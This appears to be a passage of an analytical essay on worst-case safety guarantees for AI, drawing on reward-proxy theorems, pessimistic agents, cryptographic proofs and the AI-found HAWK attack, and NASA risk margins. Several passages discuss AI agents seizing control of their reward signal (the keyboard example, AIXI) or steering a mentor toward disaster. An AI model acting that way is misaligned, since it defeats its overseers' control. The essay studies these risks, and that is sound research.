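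The theorem by Marklund and colleagues also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about any other. The cleaning robot, for example, would learn not to break white vases but learn nothing about blue ones. In a second version, outcomes fall into groups, and the agent generalizes perfectly within each group but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly reduces how much designers must specify, but people's preferences probably have much more structure than this version assumes. They explain clearly how a capable agent could turn a small omission into a disaster, but they don't establish how much designers would have to specify in practice.

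Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. Under a mild condition, optimizing some proxy to some level does better than the best policy available to an agent that knows nothing. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't give developers a way to find the right level, and holding an agent back also limits the good it can do. They also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works, a case their impossibility result doesn't cover.

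### An agent that assumes the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that is cautious about whatever it doesn't know. The agent has a large set of world models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get after any series of actions. The agent gives each model a probability, which it updates as evidence comes in.

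Before acting, the agent lists the models from most to least probable, stopping when their combined probability exceeds a number β. It calculates each policy's value under every model on the list and takes the lowest as that policy's worst-case value. It then prefers the policy with the highest worst-case value. Here is an invented example in which values run from 0 to 1.

| World model | Probability | Value of a familiar plan | Value of a new plan |
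|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 26% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 4% | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that maximized the average would choose the new plan, which averages 0.84, over the familiar one, which averages 0.57. If β is 0.95, the pessimistic agent lists only A and B and also chooses the new plan, because its worst-case value is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the familiar plan. If β is 0.99, the agent must also list C, which lowers the new plan's worst-case value to zero, so it prefers the familiar plan.

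A very pessimistic agent would hardly ever try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent samples one world model and one theory of the mentor's behavior, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor, who chooses the action. For example, if the mentor would get 0.7, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers 10 percent of the time. It always defers if its worst-case value is zero.

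Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run this agent does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring falls toward zero. Their safety theorem concerns an event E that has not happened yet. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world model. To see what c is, imagine a "doomsday" model that makes the same predictions as the true one until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent starts out thinking the doomsday model is c times as likely as the true one.

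As long as E hasn't happened, both models have made the same predictions, so no evidence can favor one over the other. If β is high enough, the doomsday model stays on the agent's list. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds another plan or defers to the mentor.

Designers can protect against E without thinking of it in advance, because the agent's set contains a doomsday model for every event that a program could recognize from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory. This makes the theorem an unusually direct answer to the problem of unknown unknowns.

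The same method may stop an agent from exploiting its own reward. Suppose the agent's experience fits both the theory that its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are and the theory that it depends on the number somebody types on a keyboard. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which theory is true. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent would not, because seizing the keyboard has little value if the reward depends on satisfaction.

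### What the guarantee leaves out

Designers have to choose β without knowing c. If w is 1 percent and c is 0.1 percent, a 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. But an event that takes a complicated program to recognize may have a much smaller c. If c is one in 100,000, the same β guarantees nothing. The designers can raise w by letting the mentor act alone at first, but they can't know c for an event nobody has imagined. They can guess how complicated such an event might be, but the guarantee then depends on that guess.

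The theorem also covers only first occurrences. Once the mentor has done something, even unwisely, the agent may repeat it. Because the theorem does not distinguish good new events from bad ones, the agent has the same reason to avoid a new cure as a new disaster.

Another of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows a subtler gap. A mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An observer who suspects a slight bias toward heads will therefore eventually become 99 percent sure of it, which probably wouldn't happen if the mentor made every choice. For β close enough to 1, the safety theorem implies that the mentor, not the agent, will probably make the choice that finally convinces the observer. An agent can therefore bring an unsuspecting mentor within one step of a disaster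 even if it never takes the last step itself.

The guarantee also assumes that the true world model is in the agent's set. If it isn't, w is zero and the formula is meaningless. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption almost harmless by including every world that a computer program could simulate. In the terms of Loch and colleagues, almost nothing could then be missing from the table of possibilities. But no computer could work with such a set. The agent is practical only if the set is very simple, and a very simple set may leave out the true model.

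Even a perfect version might not be useful. With a very high β, some model on the list may predict disaster for almost any action, and the agent could defer to its mentor for a very long time. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism was more harmful than helpful. They are more optimistic about moderate pessimism. They expect an agent with β = 0.99 to use patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real, which they think people often miss.

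### Cheaper kinds of caution

Later researchers have tried to stay cautious without considering every possible world. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the definition Laidlaw and colleagues proposed and applies worst-case reasoning to rewards. Its method trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies that all correlate well enough with the true reward. This should protect against more mistakes than training on a single proxy. But if the designers overestimate how well their proxy correlates with what they want, the true reward could lie outside the set.

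The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler test to decide when to ask its mentor for help. It acts on its own if its current state is close enough to one where it has already asked, and otherwise it asks. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. Because small risks add up over many steps, the agent's extra risk per step must shrink as it learns, so that the total stays small however long it runs.

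*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask but can decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. The agent cautiously extends what it already knows, so it can learn while giving priority to avoiding irreparable errors, provided that some of the situations it meets are close to familiar ones. Plaut proves that if all of them are far from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

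The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complicated, because the bound grows exponentially with the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. If an agent had to try ten values of each measurement, three measurements would give 1,000 combinations, and 20 would give 10²⁰. A language model's input would take far more than 20 measurements to describe. It is also hard to decide what counts as "close", since two situations can look alike but differ in the one detail that matters.

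### Proofs about whole systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes applying similar reasoning to whole AI systems. In this approach, a world model predicts the effects of an AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against the specification before they take effect. The verifier might prove, for example, that the chance of a machine overheating is below 1 percent. Such a proof, like a security proof in cryptography, holds only under its stated assumptions.

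Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such a proof applies only to a model of the world. Engineers verified that the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover would run correctly, but they had no proof that the rover would land. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to put into a model. Even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

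*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. A model that allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps much more, can still support a valid proof. Developers can also watch for observations that contradict the model, and switch to a simpler backup system when they see one.

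This is a good answer for machines whose limits engineers understand, but it is less convincing for an AI that talks to people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model that allowed for every way a person might react would probably rule out almost any conversation, while a narrower one could omit the reaction that matters. A backup system also helps only if the first observation that contradicts the model isn't already a disaster.

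Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. If the agent can use any stochastic policy, a model is unexploitable only if it ranks all policies as reality does, or if all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies avoids this result for proxies, but not always for world models.

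They get a more useful result by ignoring small mistakes. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and designers care only about cases where the model and reality disagree on the order of two policies and both see a gap of more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions about a single step, measured as a difference in probability. There are no such cases as long as the agent's planning horizon, roughly the number of steps it looks ahead, is at most

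H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

When ε is 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with errors of up to 1 percent is then safe for planning 11 steps ahead, and one with errors of up to 0.01 percent is safe for 101 steps. Making the model 100 times as accurate lets the agent plan only about nine times as far ahead. These are the longest horizons that are safe for every model with the given error, though a particular model may be safe for longer. This supports another suggestion in the reply to Dickson, to verify an AI for a short period and shut it down unless it passes again.

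Designers still need to know δ, however, and an unknown unknown can make a model's error larger than anyone thinks. They can address the problem outside the score by limiting the agent's policies, making the agent cautious or letting it keep learning what people want. Each approach is more promising than trying to write a perfect score, but each depends on some assumption about the world that designers can also get wrong, such as a list of policies, a set of models or a measure of what is familiar.

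## Cryptography and the attack on HAWK: what a worst-case proof covers

People who want worst-case design for AI often take computer security as their model. Cryptographers have tried to prove worst-case guarantees since the 1980s, and attackers do search for ways to break their systems, so the field's record shows what such guarantees achieve and how they fail.

### The security mindset

Yudkowsky explains the comparison in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Suppose a program accepts one-kilobyte inputs, of which there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰, and that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find one of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to construct one. Yudkowsky thinks the search matters here, not the hostility,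 as the defender in the diamond debate also argued.

Arbital describes the difference in terms of logic. An ordinary engineer has to find one design that works, while a security engineer has to find a design d such that

for every attack a, a fails against d.

One successful attack refutes the claim that a cryptographic scheme is secure, but failed attacks don't prove it, however many there are. A bridge also has to stand under every load within some range, but wind loads aren't chosen to make it collapse, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for whatever would break the scheme.

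Yudkowsky uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining attacks and blocking each one. Someone with a security mindset tries instead to remove the assumptions that an attack could exploit. For example, an ordinary paranoid might protect a website's password file by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the computer. But the website's software can still decrypt the file to check passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. Hiding seven keys would hardly help, since an attacker who can read two can probably read them all.

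A better design stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The website hashes whatever a user types and compares the result with the stored hash. This design's safety doesn't depend on keeping the file secret, although Yudkowsky would still guard the file in case somebody has secretly broken the hash. The design still relies on assumptions, and it can't protect a user whose password is easy to guess, such as "password".

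The same attitude leads security engineers to fix strange failures that look harmless. Many companies used to send automatic emails from an invented address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, and assumed that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank statements or details of military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by working out what the replies might contain, but a rule against using addresses it didn't control would have worked even if nobody had thought of bank statements. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, similarly treat every crash as a security flaw.

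Security engineers also prefer simple designs because they can reason about them mathematically. Arbital illustrates the danger of complexity with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Its designers added a part called a reflector, which sent each letter through the wheels a second time. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself. If codebreakers guessed that a message contained a certain phrase, they could rule out any position where a letter of the phrase matched the corresponding letter of the coded text. For a 20-letter phrase and random text, this eliminates about 54 percent of the wrong positions at a glance.

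### What a security proof says

A digital signature shows who wrote a message. The owner of a secret key uses it to sign, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. To prove that a signature scheme is secure, cryptographers first have to define an attack. In one strict definition, the attacker may ask for signatures on any messages, and it wins if it then produces any valid signature that it wasn't given, even a seemingly harmless second signature on a message the owner has already signed.

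The proof then gives a recipe that would turn any successful attack into a solution to some mathematical problem. Suppose an attack takes T steps, the recipe solves the problem in at most L × T steps, and no method can solve the problem in fewer than H steps. Leaving aside attacks that only sometimes succeed, it follows that

T ≥ H / L.

If H is 2¹²⁸ and L is 2³⁰, for instance, every attack takes at least 2⁹⁸ steps, which is far beyond any computer.

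The inequality doesn't depend on how the attack works, so it covers every attack that fits the definition, including those nobody has thought of. Defenders of worst-case design would like the same kind of guarantee for AI. Testing can't provide it, because a test covers only the attacks that somebody tries.

But H is an estimate. For example, nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, although the widely used RSA system depends on it for security. A security proof replaces a question about countless attacks with one about a single problem, which mathematicians can study for years. These proofs vary in value. In *Another look at "provable security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) examined several typical results and found convincing reasons to reject what some of the proofs suggested, while what others suggested agreed with common sense.

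### An attack outside the threat model

The cryptographer Paul Kocher found that an attacker could discover secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to process messages. In a December 1995 message, *Announce*, he warned other specialists that many existing products might be at risk.

RSA involves raising a number to a secret power. A simple program works through the secret one binary digit at a time and does an extra multiplication whenever the digit is 1, so the time it takes depends on the secret. An attacker can guess one digit, predict how long the program should take on various messages, compare the predictions with the measured times, and move on to the next digit. For a secret of 1,000 digits, this replaces one choice among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities with about 1,000 choices between two. The attack needs little computing power and often no more than a set of intercepted messages,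 according to Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996).

Factoring was as hard as before, and Kocher had not found an error in any proof. The threat models described a computer as something that takes in a message and returns an answer, but left out how long that takes. The omission was an unknown unknown, because the designers hadn't noticed they were assuming that timing didn't matter.

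Once Kocher had pointed out one such leak, others were easier to find. In *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers*, Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues gave the name "side-channel" to any attack that uses data from the way a cipher runs. They attacked three more ciphers, each through a different kind of leak. Designers could now look for side channels in general, but people were already relying on the products by the time someone found the first one.

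### HAWK and its hard problem

The other weak point of a proof is the problem it assumes is hard. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers to propose more signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. One proposal, HAWK, was attractive because it was efficient. In May 2026 it became one of nine candidates to reach the third round. NIST's report said that a main challenge for HAWK would be to better understand its "relatively novel security assumptions", according to a reply to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

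The assumptions behind HAWK's proof had already failed once. The proof assumes that an attacker who has seen many solutions to a problem will still find it hard to produce a new one. Simple transformations of the old solutions don't count as new, so the definition has to list them. In 2024 researchers found a transformation missing from the list that made the problem easy, and the HAWK team added it. The proof was supposed to make listing attacks unnecessary, but it still depended on its designers listing every such transformation.

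Van Gent and Pulles examined the amended definition in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (2025) and proved that anyone who found one more such transformation could recover a secret key far more easily than the designers had estimated. They took this as evidence that these transformations are hard to find, but admitted that the underlying problem might instead be easier than people assumed.

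They also pointed out that the proof guarantees nothing at the key sizes HAWK uses. At those sizes the problem in the proof is trivial, so H in the inequality is tiny. Larger keys would give a meaningful guarantee but make HAWK less compact. The designers had therefore chosen the key sizes by working out how long the best known attacks would take.

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced a better attack. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK had by then survived two years of expert review. A researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, gave the model occasional guidance. The key idea was to find one of the extra transformations that van Gent and Pulles had warned about. Several copies of the model worked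 together, and one rejected this idea as infeasible before another made it work.

The table shows the number of steps needed to recover a secret key. The figures for the two larger versions are from *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026). The figures for HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers offered as a challenge, are from Anthropic's announcement and may be based on a different way of counting steps.

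| Version | Earlier estimate | New attack | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | about 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 8 × 10³¹ times |

Anthropic says that the attack effectively cuts HAWK's key strength in half, meaning that HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure. But the exponents in the table fall by only 28 to 41 percent. The attack recovers a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about ten million years to recover a HAWK-512 key.

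HAWK was therefore much weaker than its designers had promised. The team confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day (The Hacker News, 2026). Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that people could still use HAWK securely, but that it would no longer be efficient enough to compete. Other schemes have failed more completely. Anthropic gives the example of SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, which an attacker can break in an hour on a laptop.

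### Did anyone see it coming?

HAWK's weakness was closer to a listed risk than to an unknown unknown. NIST had singled out the security assumptions for study, and van Gent and Pulles had described what an attacker could do with an extra transformation. The experts, like the builders of Circored, knew what they had yet to understand but not what they would find.

People were also close to finding the attack themselves. In June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues posted what they thought was a break of HAWK, then found a mistake in it. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Mureau and Pellet-Mary, in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, presented an attack that shrinks the problem an attacker has to solve by a quarter, while Anthropic's shrinks it by half. They mention a third attack, about as strong as theirs, that appeared around the same time. Ducas says three or four earlier attempts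 had come very close. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), notes that the attack used well-known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

So the case is weak evidence that AI systems find attacks people can't imagine, but better evidence that a design's apparent strength can depend on who has tried to break it. HAWK's key sizes relied on a forecast that nobody would soon find a much better attack, and experts had tested that forecast for two years. Then a model that hadn't existed for most of that time disproved it in 60 hours. Green worries that too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, even old ones such as RSA's, for anyone to be sure that no better attacks exist.

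### What each side can learn from cryptography

The best support for worst-case design comes from cases where engineers closed off a whole class of attacks. *Security Mindset* draws lessons for AI from a security professional's more than 20 years of attacking and defending systems. One client's website had a flaw that let attackers plant their own code in its pages. Every year the client added a filter against the latest version of the attack, and the security professional got through with a slightly different one. A proper fix would have made browsers treat everything users typed as text, never as code, which would have stopped all the versions at once. The author eventually found ways to make it impossible for developers to introduce about 80 percent of the flaws in web applications.

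Thaman's hardened test environment worked in a similar way. But the software industry spent years on wrong fixes before it learned how to fix this flaw. The author therefore recommends keeping lists of known attacks, even though they don't stop new ones, because a long enough list may reveal what the attacks have in common. Side channels have a similar history. In both cases engineers learned which class of attack to defend against by watching systems fail, which they could do because the failures were survivable. When attackers stole data from the retailer TJX in one of the largest breaches in history, its share price soon recovered. Someone who expects a first critical try with AI can't count on learning this way.

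Defenders of worst-case alignment can point out that HAWK's designers gave up a meaningful proof to keep the keys small, and that the attack succeeded against the resulting scheme. Critics can answer that other developers will make the same trade if a full guarantee makes their product uncompetitive. Both are right, but larger keys would have made the proof meaningful only if its hard problem really was hard, and the team had already had to amend that problem once.

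"Any exploit" in cryptography always means any exploit within a model. A proof removes unknown unknowns from inside the model, but they can remain in the description of the attacker or in the estimate of H. This is progress, because reviewers can examine a few assumptions far more thoroughly than every possible attack. NIST could tell researchers which of HAWK's assumptions to study, but nobody could have given a similar warning about timing attacks, because the threat models didn't include time.

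Cryptographers also leave a margin for errors in their estimates. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data by repeating the same operation, with ten rounds in the standard version. Mythos Preview also found a way to make the best attacks on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. That attack is still completely impractical, and the full cipher has three more rounds. HAWK had a much smaller margin. "We went one step too far," Ducas says, comparing its design with the methods NIST has already standardized.

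### Does alignment have definitions like these?

A security proof for a signature scheme needs a precise definition of a break, a threat model, and a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. Alignment researchers have some of these pieces, such as Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy and Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, but they have not agreed on a full set for a general AI system. Guaranteed safe AI would still need a precise specification of harm.

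Even an exact definition can be useless. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), a theorist recalls a man who wanted to prove that his operating system was secure and had written a formula meant to express that it had no leaks. The theorist showed him that every function satisfies the formula, so he would learn nothing about the system by proving it. If a definition of "aligned" had a similar fault, a correct proof could give developers confidence in a dangerous AI.

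So far, formal definitions in alignment have probably been more useful for exposing bad designs than for establishing good ones. Arbital's example is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that tries to maximize a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Because Hutter had specified the agent completely, everyone could agree that Hay was right, and nobody could reply that AIXI was meant to work differently.

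Cryptographers also have secret keys, which let their owners do in an instant what would take an attacker millions of years, so a defender can win even against a much cleverer opponent. Nobody has found anything comparable that would let people reliably check the plans of an AI that understands the world better than they do. The security professional guesses, on intuition alone, that alignment is several orders of magnitude harder than securing software. They know more about software security, their own field, and doubt that more than a few substantial programs would survive a year in which anyone who found a flaw could claim a million dollars.

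Unlike cryptographers, who can't influence what an attacker wants, AI developers decide how to train the AI. Arbital accepts that a successfully aligned AI wouldn't be an adversary, and developers who built one could manage with much weaker guarantees than a cryptographer needs. But they would struggle to tell whether they had succeeded. Anyone can check the attack on HAWK-256 by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key, but developers have no equally clear test of what an AI wants.

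## NASA's safety margins for unknown risks

The extra rounds in AES protect it against errors that its designers can't name. Builders left safety margins for the same reason long before computers. Suppose an engineer expects a beam to carry at most 10 tons but makes it strong enough for 30, a safety factor of 3. If the load turns out to be 50 percent heavier than expected and the steel 40 percent weaker, the beam has to carry 15 tons and can carry 18, so it holds. It would still hold if rust that nobody had considered took away another tenth of its strength. The engineer doesn't have to list these errors, as long as the safety factor is bigger than their combined effect.

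The philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson argue that engineers use safety margins to guard against uncertainty as well as risks with known odds. Hansson and the engineering ethicist Neelke Doorn compared safety factors with calculated probabilities of failure and concluded that the two complement each other. Calculated probabilities help designers decide which known dangers to reduce first, while safety factors can also cover dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability, such as an undiscovered type of failure.

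Extra strength protects only against failures that strength can prevent. A stronger beam will still fall if the ground under it gives way. Safety specialists working for NASA looked for a broader margin, applied to the probability of disaster from any cause.

### How risky was the Space Shuttle?

In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the chains of events that could destroy a vehicle, estimate the probability of each, and add them up. Anything missing from the list counts as zero. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett collected the estimates engineers made for the Shuttle over 28 years.

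| Date of estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| 1982, from engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995, covering part of the vehicle | 1 in 131 |
| 1998, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010, covering the whole vehicle | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the final risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at earlier dates. The estimate for the first flight, in 1981, was 1 in 12, which is between 80 and 800 times the 1982 estimate.

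The 1982 estimate was little more than a guess, so for a fairer comparison Benjamin and colleagues estimated what a detailed assessment would have found at each date without knowing what the Challenger and Columbia accidents later revealed. The curve they fitted to these known risks starts at about 1 in 45, so the first flight was nearly four times as dangerous as a good assessment would have suggested. The actual risk was about five times the assessed risk just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, and about three times by the 87th.

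These ratios depend heavily on the later model. If the risk was 1 in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only 12 percent, compared with 58 percent at 1 in 45. But the loss of the 25th was almost four times as likely at 1 in 12. The two effects nearly cancel, so the flight record up to Challenger fits both risks about equally well. The 1 in 12 estimate relies on what engineers later learned about the parts that failed, and hindsight may have made it too high.

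Before Challenger, engineers knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before Columbia, they knew that foam falling off the fuel tank could damage the vehicle. Strictly speaking, then, neither accident was an unknown unknown. Benjamin and colleagues call these risks "underappreciated" and blame insufficiently tested models and overconfidence after earlier successes. They think engineers had found most of the Shuttle's truly unknown risks before its first flight, because much of the technology was mature and the new parts had been tested extensively. The Shuttle's factor of 5 therefore mostly corrects for risks that were listed but underestimated.

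### Other rockets and nuclear reactors

Nuclear power has better examples of causes missing from the list. In 1975 the first detailed assessment of American reactors put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three such accidents, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. The assessment left out the possibility that poor control-room instruments could mislead operators, as they did at Three Mile Island. The operators' mistakes at Chernobyl were also outside the scope of risk analyses at the time. Only Fukushima came from a known risk, and counting it alone gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the original estimate.

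Luck probably doesn't explain the three accidents, though three is a small sample. If the true risk had been 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents by 2012 would have been about 4 percent.

Rockets have failed far more often, so there is more data on their failures. Among launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1999, 28 percent of the first five launches failed, compared with 7 percent of all launches. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments usually underestimate early failures because they describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many of its faults.

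The gap varied a lot between rockets. The Soviet Union developed the Soyuz family in a great hurry, and the rockets' early risk was about ten times what the known causes would explain. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. The Delta rocket had almost no gap, but its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed on five of its first ten launches. They replaced the parts that had proved unreliable on Thor.

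### What it took to reduce the risk

Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk of a new rocket typically halves in about 40 flights. They describe it with the curve

P(n) = P₀ e^(−0.018n),

where n is the number of flights so far and P₀ is the risk at the start. The same rate fits the Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz, which they attribute to a policy of fixing each fault as soon as it caused trouble.

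The Shuttle's risk fell less smoothly. Hamlin found that it hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent. Some years later, NASA had to stop using Freon to apply foam to the tank, after which more foam broke off and the risk rose by about 80 percent. The changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 percent. Orr (2015) cites Hamlin's figure of 1 in 90 for one of the last flights, compared with a risk about seven and a half times as high in 1981.

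If the risk starts at 1 in 12 and follows the curve, the expected number of losses over the life of the program is (1/12)/0.018, or between four and five. An unmanned rocket program can tolerate that many losses, and the builders of Circored could likewise tolerate setbacks. But if a single failure is irreversible, the safety margin has to be big enough on the first flight.

### The proposed multiplier

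NASA already required reserves for a project's cost, schedule and weight, but not for its calculated probability of disaster. In its 2014 report, NASA's safety advisory panel called for "a healthy margin" between that number and the highest acceptable risk. Dezfuli, Benjamin and colleagues, in *NASA System Safety Handbook*, developed guidelines for one, and Benjamin and colleagues adapted them. If R is the ratio of unknown and underappreciated risk to known risk, then

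total risk ≈ known risk × (1 + R).

They consider R = 4 typical of complex systems with little or no operating experience, which means multiplying the calculated risk by 5. The table simplifies their guidelines, which they offer as an indication and not as a rule.

| System | Multiply known risk by | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the risk has stopped falling | 1 | Later flights of all four rockets |
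| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure, and safety ahead of cost | about 2 | Delta |
| New technology and time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and managers who consult their staff | about 3 | The Shuttle, if the reforms after Columbia had come first |
| New technology and time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | about 5 | The Shuttle as it was |
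| New technology, extreme time pressure, and safety well behind cost or schedule | up to 10 | Soyuz |

Suppose NASA will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew of a new spacecraft, and its engineers calculate a known risk of 1 in 300. The design meets the limit on known risk alone, but a multiplier of 5 raises the estimated total to 1 in 60, which is too high. To pass, the engineers would have to reduce the known risk to 1 in 500, leaving four-fifths of the allowance for risks they had missed or underestimated.

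The managers can also pass without changing the spacecraft. If they put safety ahead of the schedule and consult their staff, the multiplier falls to 3 and the estimate to 3/300, exactly 1 in 100. There is good reason to take management into account, since the investigators of both Shuttle accidents cited pressure to meet schedules and budgets. But doing so also invites abuse, because the people who want to launch may be the ones who rate their own management.

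Multiplying the known risk to estimate the total assumes that measures against known risks also reduce unknown ones. They often do. After Columbia, for example, astronauts began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. But a narrow fix doesn't reduce other risks. If engineers halve the known risk from 1 in 300 to 1 in 600 by fixing one particular valve, the formula lowers the total from 1 in 60 to 1 in 120. But if the other risks stay at 4 in 300, the true total falls only to 1 in 67.

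### What would the margin be measured in for an AI?

A leading AI company probably belongs in one of the last two rows of the table, because it works under heavy time pressure and scales up a new technology beyond anyone's experience. But it is hard to find a risk estimate to multiply. Benjamin and colleagues warn that their multipliers apply only to a full assessment, not one that omits important sources of risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) aims to bring such assessments to AI. According to the paper, current methods often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions, and often make no serious attempt to cover all the ways an AI could cause harm.

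Developers have therefore tried other units. Anthropic (2023) measured its margin in "effective compute", roughly the computing needed to train an equally capable model without improvements in method. It promised to test for dangerous capabilities every time effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

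Suppose a model triggers the warning at 1 unit of effective compute and becomes dangerous at 6. If Anthropic tests it just below 1 unit, it passes. The next test, just below 4 units, triggers the warning, and the model would still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous. But if the dangerous capability appears at 3 units, the model can reach it between the two tests. The buffer therefore depends on predicting how much more training separates the warning from the danger.

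In the October 2024 entry of its public changelog, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't predict buffers confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities grew fairly smoothly with scale. The new version of the policy replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates, kept the fourfold steps, and lengthened the interval from three months to six.

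Anthropic has also dropped the fourfold steps. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains no numerical buffer and no schedule of tests tied to compute. Anthropic instead promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe enough. A careful argument may include evidence that a formula would leave out. But outsiders could check much more easily whether Anthropic had tested at four times the compute than whether an argument leaves enough room for error.

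A buffer also works only if the developer stops on reaching it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. The 2026 version commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when they have strong protections of their own. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development.

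### Acting before the proof

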